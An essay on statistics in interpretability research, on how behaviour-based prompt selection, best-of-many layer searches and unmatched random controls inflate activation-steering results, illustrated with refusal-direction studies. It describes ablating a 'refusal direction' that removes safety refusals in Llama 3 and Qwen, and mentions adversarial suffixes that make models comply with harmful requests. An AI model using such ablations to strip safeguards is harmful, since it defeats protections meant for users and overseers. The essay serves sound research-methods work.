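**Selection and analysis need separate generations.** Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) recommends taking two baseline measurements, one to select the subjects and the other to analyse them, preferably on different occasions. For a language model, this means generating new answers with new random seeds. Rescoring the old answers would remove only the judge's chance errors, because the request was selected on those same answers. Averaging several runs does not solve the problem if the same runs were used for selection. If a researcher runs each request five times, keeps those with at least four refusals and reports the average of the same five runs as her baseline, that baseline is too high.

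**Control directions on the same selected requests.** In the invented experiment, the random directions ran on the same 100 requests as the candidate. Regression to the mean and one-sided flips affect both equally, so on average neither contributes to the 16-point gap between them. The original 38 points then split into 18 from regression, 4 from general disturbance and 16 specific to the candidate, although how the researcher chose her direction may have inflated the last figure. Of the remedies here, only this one handles sampled and greedy decoding equally well on a selected set.

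The 16-point gap still applies only to requests that pass the filter. If the candidate affects borderline requests more than firmly refused ones, the gap will be smaller with a stricter filter and larger with a looser one, and each result will be valid for the requests it covers.

**The unselected pool.** A researcher can also run the candidate and the controls on all 1,000 requests. Without selection there is no regression to the mean, and the model's answers can change either way. The effect will usually look smaller, because the pool includes requests that the model already answers, where there is no refusal to remove. The net change can also hide changes that cancel out, as it did for the random direction that changed 80 answers and left the total at 800. For each direction, a paper should report how many requests went from refusal to compliance and how many went the other way. Readers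 can then calculate the effect on the refused subset and the correct floor for it. This takes ten times as many generations as using the 100 selected requests.

Scientifically Sound also recommends analysis of covariance, which adjusts each subject's change for its baseline score. This can't work after a single screening run, because every selected request has the same baseline score of 100%, which leaves no differences to adjust for. The regression formula could predict the drop, but it requires the pool's average and the correlation between runs, and estimating that correlation requires running the model at least twice.

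Other corrections have a mixed record. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) reviews methods for relating change to initial values and notes that with only two sets of data, such as tests before and after treatment, even latent change score modelling is susceptible to regression to the mean. Doctors often have to rely on a correction because they can't go back and repeat a patient's pre-treatment blood pressure reading, but a researcher can rerun a language model's baseline at any time and should do that instead.

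### Filters in published experiments

A filter matters most when it acts on the prompts that produce the reported effect. The earlier work that traced refusal to a single direction used separate prompts to compute the direction, choose among versions of it and test it. It filtered out harmful prompts on which the model seemed more likely to comply than refuse, and harmless ones on which it seemed more likely to refuse. The filter used the probabilities of the tokens that typically begin a refusal, not sampled answers.

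The researchers say the filter covered the validation and test sets. However, they calculated the error bars of their main refusal results for 100 prompts, the full size of the harmful test collection. The filter therefore seems to have removed none of the test prompts used for those results, and we shouldn't assume that selection inflated the results. Filtering the validation prompts could still have influenced which direction the researchers chose.

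*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) selected its test prompts by behaviour, using 25 on which the model Minerva-7B gave a false answer although it apparently had the true one available internally. Ablating the direction for the false answer's token produced the true answer on 11 prompts and made the answer worse on three. Since every prompt started with a wrong answer, the share of true answers could only rise, and any disturbance to the model might have raised it somewhat.

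The researchers rightly ran a random direction on the same 25 prompts as a check. It changed the text of seven answers but corrected none. The candidate corrected 11 answers that the random direction did not. If each of these differences had been equally likely to favour either direction, the two-sided probability of a result this lopsided would be 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or .00098.

This comparison makes ordinary fluctuation an unlikely explanation, since it would have affected both runs. The evidence against general disturbance is weaker because the control, like most random ablations, may have disturbed the model much less than the candidate, which changed 22 of the 25 answers. Even for that one random direction, zero corrections in 25 prompts is compatible with a true correction rate of up to 11% on prompts of this kind.

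Researchers may also have to drop prompts for technical reasons, for example when they can't apply an intervention at the intended size. If they drop a prompt for the candidate but keep it for the controls, the two are no longer tested on the same prompts. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) avoids this in experiments that swap one direction in the activations for another. It counts an item only if the swap and all four matched random controls meet numerical tolerances fixed in advance, and otherwise drops all five.

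They also decide this from the unedited activations and the planned edits, before they see the edited model's output scores, so they can't drop items because the results are inconvenient. Tests that swap in both directions use only items that qualify both ways. The results describe only items on which all the edits were possible, and the paper acknowledges that this selection and the small samples limit its precision.

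In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, which measures how steering one behaviour affects 66 others, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) chose prompts without regard to behaviour. They took 16 prompts at even intervals from each of six pools, which range from ambiguous requests to borderline harmful ones. For example, they took every 24th or 25th of the 362 ambiguous requests. They fixed the sample before generating any answers and used it for every model, steering strength and random seed.

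Their score also needs no screening run. For each prompt, they generated four answers at each of five steering strengths and fitted a line to the judge's ratings. The slope measures the effect of steering. A prompt that usually gets high ratings has a higher line but not a steeper one, so its starting level doesn't count as an effect.

In a small control, random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength changed the ratings by only about 0.007 on a scale that mostly ran from 1 to 4. That is a reasonable floor for the average effect on an unselected sample. Someone who tested only prompts that the same models had refused would need to measure the floor again, because increases and decreases that cancel across the whole sample might not cancel among those prompts.

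## When the direction, layer or strength is picked for its effect

A researcher who tries many directions, layers or strengths and keeps the one with the largest effect has picked an extreme measurement, as she did when she kept only the requests that the model had refused. The effect will usually be smaller when she measures it again.

### The best of many noisy results

Each measured effect is a true effect plus a chance error. The setting with the largest measured effect may have a large true effect, a favourable error, or both, so on average its measured effect overstates its true effect. If no setting has any effect, the chosen setting's measured effect is entirely error.

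This error grows with the number of settings the researcher tries. Suppose that m settings have no true effect and that their measured effects are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Each measured effect is below x with probability Φ(x), so the largest is below x with probability Φ(x)ᵐ. For 32 settings, the largest measured effect has a median of 2.03 and a mean of 2.07.

| Settings tried | Average of the largest, in standard deviations | In points, if the standard deviation is 5 |
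|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 9 |
| 32 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 13 |
| 160 | 2.7 | 13 |

If chance moves each score by 5 points, the best of 32 layers will show an effect of about 10 points even if steering does nothing at any of them. Using four times as many prompts would halve both the chance variation and the false effect.

The overstatement is worst for small effects. Suppose steering has a true effect of 20 points at one layer and none at the other 31. That layer will nearly always score highest, and its score will be too high by only about a tenth of a point on average. If the true effect is 5 points, that layer will score highest only about one time in six, and the best score will average about 11 points.

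Effects at neighbouring layers are usually similar, because each layer only adds to the activations it receives. This correlation reduces the overstatement. If every pair of layers has correlation ρ, each score is the sum of a part common to all layers, with variance ρ, and an independent part, with variance 1 − ρ. The common part shifts all the scores together and averages zero, so it adds nothing to the expected maximum. The independent parts have standard deviation √(1 − ρ), so the expected maximum shrinks by that factor. With a correlation of .75, the best of 32 layers would show about 5 points instead of 10. This formula is only a guide, because nearby layers are more alike than distant ones.

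Some of the spread among random directions may also reflect real differences in their effects. In the invented experiment, the variance among them is 25 squared points, of which 10 come from differences that would persist on other requests of the same kind. If the researcher ran 32 random directions and kept the best, that direction would lower refusals by about 10 points more than the average one. By the regression formula, about 4 of these points would remain on new requests. Testing on new data removes the luck, but not the advantage she gained by searching through 32 directions.

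### How researchers chose the refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024), the first study to trace refusal to a single direction, used a search of this kind on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a candidate refusal direction at each layer for each token that the chat format places after the user's request. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidates.

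They then compared the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They discarded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, those whose ablation changed the model's output on harmless requests too much, and those that didn't push the model towards refusal when added. From the rest, they kept the direction whose ablation lowered refusal most. At this stage they measured refusal by the probabilities of the tokens that typically begin a refusal, so they didn't have to generate full answers for every candidate.

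The main test used 100 harmful requests that were not used to build or choose the direction. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate was 95% without intervention and 1% after ablation. These rates come from a phrase search, and a second model separately classified the answers as harmful or not. In another test, adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

Arditi and colleagues did not test any random directions. Their only random control was for a different claim, about adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that make a model comply with a harmful request when appended to it. One such suffix reduced the activations' component along the refusal direction more than random suffixes of the same length did. This control shows that appending arbitrary text isn't enough to produce that reduction, but it doesn't show what ablating other directions would do.

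### A small reproduction with a random direction

The study dates from June 2024, and later experiments have added some of the missing controls. In June 2026, Leung repeated the procedure on small models in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?* and ran every test a second time with a random direction of the same length. Before running any model, Leung wrote into the code that a candidate direction would succeed only if it changed the refusal rate by at least 50 points from the baseline and by at least 25 points more than the random direction did.

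Gemma 3 1B refused only about 40% of the harmful requests without intervention. Leung had set a minimum of 50% for a model to count as testable, and so moved on to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Changing models can also be a form of selection, but Leung switched because of the baseline refusal rate, not the candidate's effect, so the change didn't favour a large effect.

For Qwen, Leung picked layer 14 because it had the largest effect on validation data, and then measured the refusal rate on separate requests.

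| Test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | No intervention | Candidate direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, harmful requests | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Addition, harmless requests | 16% | 84% | 9% |

The search picked the same layer with a second random seed, which changed both the sample of requests and the fitted direction. After ablation, the refusal rate was 12% for the candidate and 100% for the control. After addition, it was 94% for the candidate and 19% for the control. All the published rates are consistent with a test set of 32 requests, so differences of a few points between the two seeds mean little.

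Leung concludes that the control rules out the explanation that any large perturbation would have worked. The addition test supports this for the one random direction used, because both added vectors had the same length. The ablation test supports it much less. Ablating a random direction hardly changes the activation, whatever the vector's length, so a refusal rate of 100% under that control was nearly certain in advance.

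### What a very large effect settles

Chance and selection among noisy candidates can't explain a drop from 95% to 1% on 100 new requests. If the validation scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 160 ineffective candidates might have looked 13 points better than average, but that advantage would have disappeared on the test requests.

General disruption of the model is also an unlikely explanation. The judge found harmful content in the answers, which a broken model would rarely produce, and Arditi and colleagues report little effect on the models' other capabilities. Korznikov and colleagues found that random steering can raise compliance, but only by a few points on average in the models they tested.

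Hundreds of isotropic controls would therefore add little support for the claim that this ablation lowers refusals far more than ablating an ordinary random direction would. Even three would be enough if their effects spanned no more than 20 points. Three values in that range have a standard deviation of at most 11.5 points, so a result would fall outside the prediction interval if it were more than about 57 points from their mean. The observed distance is 94 points. This calculation assumes a bell curve, but for ablation we also know from the geometry that random directions remove almost nothing. The number of controls matters more for a result like the 16-point gap in the invented experiment, which has no such margin.

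The size of the effect doesn't show what the direction represents, because the plausible alternatives are other meaningful directions, not isotropic random ones. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does, and allow that it may represent something else, such as harm or danger. Later studies have found many other meaningful directions that work. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that cones of directions can mediate refusal, each containing infinitely many directions.

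Joad and colleagues found that their 11 refusal directions form clusters, with refusals on safety grounds closer to one another than to refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions nevertheless steer alike, and sparse-autoencoder features suggest this is because they share a core of refusal features. Each direction also adds features of its own that affect the style of the refusal. A researcher who used only steering could have concluded that there was a single mechanism, but components of refusal remained after ablation.

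Very large effects can make specificity harder to test. If the candidate lowers the refusal rate to 1% and a related direction lowers it to 2%, both rates are near the minimum, and we can't tell from them which direction has the stronger influence. Using a weaker intervention, or measuring a logit difference instead of the refusal rate, would leave room for the two to differ.

### Choosing on one set of data and testing on another

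Neuroscientists encountered the same problem in brain imaging. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and a researcher might select those that respond most strongly to faces. If she then uses the same scans to report how strongly they respond, she will find a response even in pure noise. Kriegeskorte and colleagues described this error, also known as double dipping, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). Selecting volumes this way is legitimate, but measuring their response requires data that was not used to select them.

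The remedy is to make every choice on one set of prompts and report the effect on another. Bonás and colleagues went further in their study of harmful tool use, dividing 108 scenarios into four sets so that each choice had its own data.

| Purpose | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Building the direction | 35 |
| Choosing the layer | 16 |
| Choosing the strength | 17 |
| Measuring the effect | 40 |

Related requests stayed in the same set, together with their translations and repeated answers. If a scenario had been in the strength set in English and in the test set in another language, the test data would not have been new. The researchers also chose the layer without steering. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether the model would propose a harmful action, and they kept the layer where the classifier was most accurate.

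A small validation set can lead to a poor choice, though it doesn't bias the final measurement. For one of the Qwen models, the set used to choose the layer contained only two harmful responses, both from the same family of scenarios, and Bonás and colleagues warn that this limits its reliability. If the chosen layer was bad, the test would give an unbiased estimate of a weaker effect than the method could have achieved.

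Comparing results on the examples used for selection with results on new examples shows how much selection inflated the effect. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a model to keep track of a changing state and then steered it towards a different one. They selected the steering strength on the training examples. At that strength, steering produced the intended next state in 65.6% of those examples and 64.3% of new ones. The drop was small, probably because they selected only the strength and the effect was large.

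In a second experiment, the researchers chose the task, layer and strength on calibration data, then tested each model on 64 new prompts. The chosen task was changing present-tense verbs to the past tense for Qwen and translating English into Spanish for Llama. They note that they picked these settings for a strong effect, so the results show how steering works when it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds. Testing on new prompts corrects the estimate for the chosen setting, but doesn't make that setting typical of the ones they passed over.

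Choosing the strength by its effect can also lead to interventions much larger than anything that occurs naturally in the model. Shih and colleagues compared their steering vectors with the median difference between activations on prompts that demonstrated the task and on prompts with the demonstrations scrambled. The vector was 77 times as long as that difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Vectors reduced to the natural size had little effect. The large vectors reliably change the answer, including on new prompts, but evidently not by recreating the activation the model would normally have at that layer. Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same size, whereas Llama responded selectively to the task direction. The researchers conclude that specificity has to be measured for each vector.

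Test data stay valid only as long as nobody uses them to make choices. If a researcher gets a disappointing result on the test set, tries another layer and tests again, the test set has become part of the search. The same is true if she tests five directions and reports only the best.

### Giving every control the same search

If the candidate went through a search and the controls didn't, the comparison is unequal even on held-out data. Researchers often try the candidate at many layers and strengths, then run their random directions only at the setting that worked best for the candidate, as Bonás and colleagues did. A random direction might have had its largest effect at another layer, or at a strength that would have ruined the model's answers if applied to the candidate.

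Suppose that the researcher in the invented experiment had found her 62% by trying all 32 layers on the same 100 requests, and had run the random directions only at the winning layer. At that layer, about one random direction in 1,500 would match the candidate. But a random direction that could also use its best layer would have 32 chances. If effects were independent across layers and equally spread at each, the probability of at least one match would be

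1 − (1 − 1/1,500)³² = 2.1%

or about one in 47. The candidate still looks unusual, but the evidence is some 30 times weaker than the comparison at one layer suggested. If the effects were perfectly correlated across layers, the search would have given the candidate no advantage and the original figure would stand. The true value lies somewhere between, and the researcher can find it by letting the controls search too.

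A researcher who picks the direction, layer or strength for its effect can correct for that selection by repeating the whole search for each control. At every layer, she draws a random direction or rebuilds the direction from shuffled labels, then applies the same filters, strengths and selection rule as for the candidate. She compares the candidate's best result with each control's best result. The rank p-value is valid because the candidate and each control have had the same number of attempts. If she also chooses every winner on validation prompts and measures it on test prompts, lucky validation scores don't inflate either side's result.

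The researcher has to decide in advance what to do when no version of a control passes the filters. Many random directions would probably fail a filter like the one in the refusal study, which requires that adding the direction push the model towards refusal. A control that fails counts as one that doesn't match the candidate. Dropping it would leave only the controls that resemble a successful candidate, and comparing the candidate with that null distribution would be too strict a test.

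Label-shuffled directions become even harder to beat after a search over layers and token positions, because the search selects the most effective version of each, often the one most closely aligned with the candidate direction. The cosine similarity between each selected control and the candidate at the same layer shows whether this has happened.

Running 59 controls at one layer on 100 requests takes 5,900 answers, and running them at 32 layers takes 188,800. The search in the refusal study took less computation because it used only the probabilities of the first tokens on a few dozen prompts. If the candidate and the controls all go through such a search, the researcher has to generate full answers only at the layer picked for each direction, and the controls again need 5,900 answers.

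When a full search would take too much compute, researchers can still compare the candidate with other directions at the same layer and strength. On fresh test data, this comparison shows whether the other directions have as large an effect. It doesn't show whether a search through random directions would have found something equally good.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B against three sparse-autoencoder features at once, and its recipes and repair instructions turned into sentences full of placeholder text. A detector for such text flagged 7 of 72 answers (9.7%). When they instead used 50 random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount, the detector flagged 6 of 2,400 answers (0.25%).

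The rates of 9.7% for the three features and 0.25% for the random directions differ far too much for chance errors in individual answers to explain. But the researchers found the three features, and the strength at which the damage appears, by searching many features and strengths, while they ran most of the random directions at only one strength. The detector also checks for the kind of damage the three features cause, so it could miss a different kind caused by a random direction. Each of the 50 random directions also produced only 48 of the 2,400 answers. If all six flagged answers came from one direction, its rate would be 12.5%, higher than that of the three features. Reporting the rate for each direction would show whether this happened, without any new runs.

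### A test based on the maximum

The same study also includes a permutation test that compares the best result from the real data with the best results from shuffled data. Before steering, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for features that are more active when a model talks about its inner life. They collected answers to 20 introspective questions, such as what fascinates the model, and 20 practical ones, such as how to make tomato soup. For Qwen3-1.7B, one group held 1,633 introspective answers that used words from a cluster about mind and philosophy, and another held 1,994 practical answers. They then used a sparse autoencoder to measure the average activity of about 32,000 features in each group.

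With that many features, some will differ between any two groups of answers. To find how large the largest difference would be by chance, the researchers pooled the answers, divided them at random into groups of the original sizes, recalculated the difference for every feature, and recorded only the largest. They repeated this 200 times.

The largest difference averaged 1.43 under random grouping, while the largest difference between the real groups was 31.55. If none of the 200 random maxima reached that value, the p-value is 1/201, or .005. It needs no correction for the number of features, because each random maximum was also taken over all 32,000 features. With Holm's correction, a researcher would need about 640,000 permutations before any single feature could reach .05. The test also accounts for correlation between features, because each answer keeps all its feature values when it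 changes groups, which preserves the correlations in the random data.

The 95th percentile of the random maxima can serve as a threshold for every feature. If the grouping is arbitrary, there is only a 5% chance that any feature exceeds it. This threshold favours features with large activations because the researchers compared raw differences, so a feature with low but very consistent activity could distinguish the groups well and still fall below it. They avoided standardised differences because noise in the autoencoder's reconstruction inflated them.

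Shuffling single answers probably makes the null distribution too narrow. There are only 40 questions, with 100 answers to each, and answers to the same question, such as one about tomato soup, resemble one another. Random grouping spreads these similar answers evenly over both groups, whereas the real groups keep them together, as shuffling whole questions would. Even if all answers to a question were identical, the typical random difference would be nearly ten times as large, which would put the average maximum at roughly 14. The observed 31.55 is more than twice that, so there is little doubt that some difference exists.

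The result concerns only activations. It shows that at least one feature is more active in one kind of answer than in the other. That difference could be a consequence of the words in the answer rather than a cause of them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered the feature they ranked highest, which isn't the one with the largest raw difference, because their ranking combined two standardised differences.

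A maximum-based test of steering would follow the same steps but measure changes in behaviour. For each shuffle of the labels, the researcher would rebuild the direction at every layer, steer the model with each one and record the largest change. The activation test takes little computing time because it can reuse stored activations, but the steering test has to run the model again at every layer for every shuffle.
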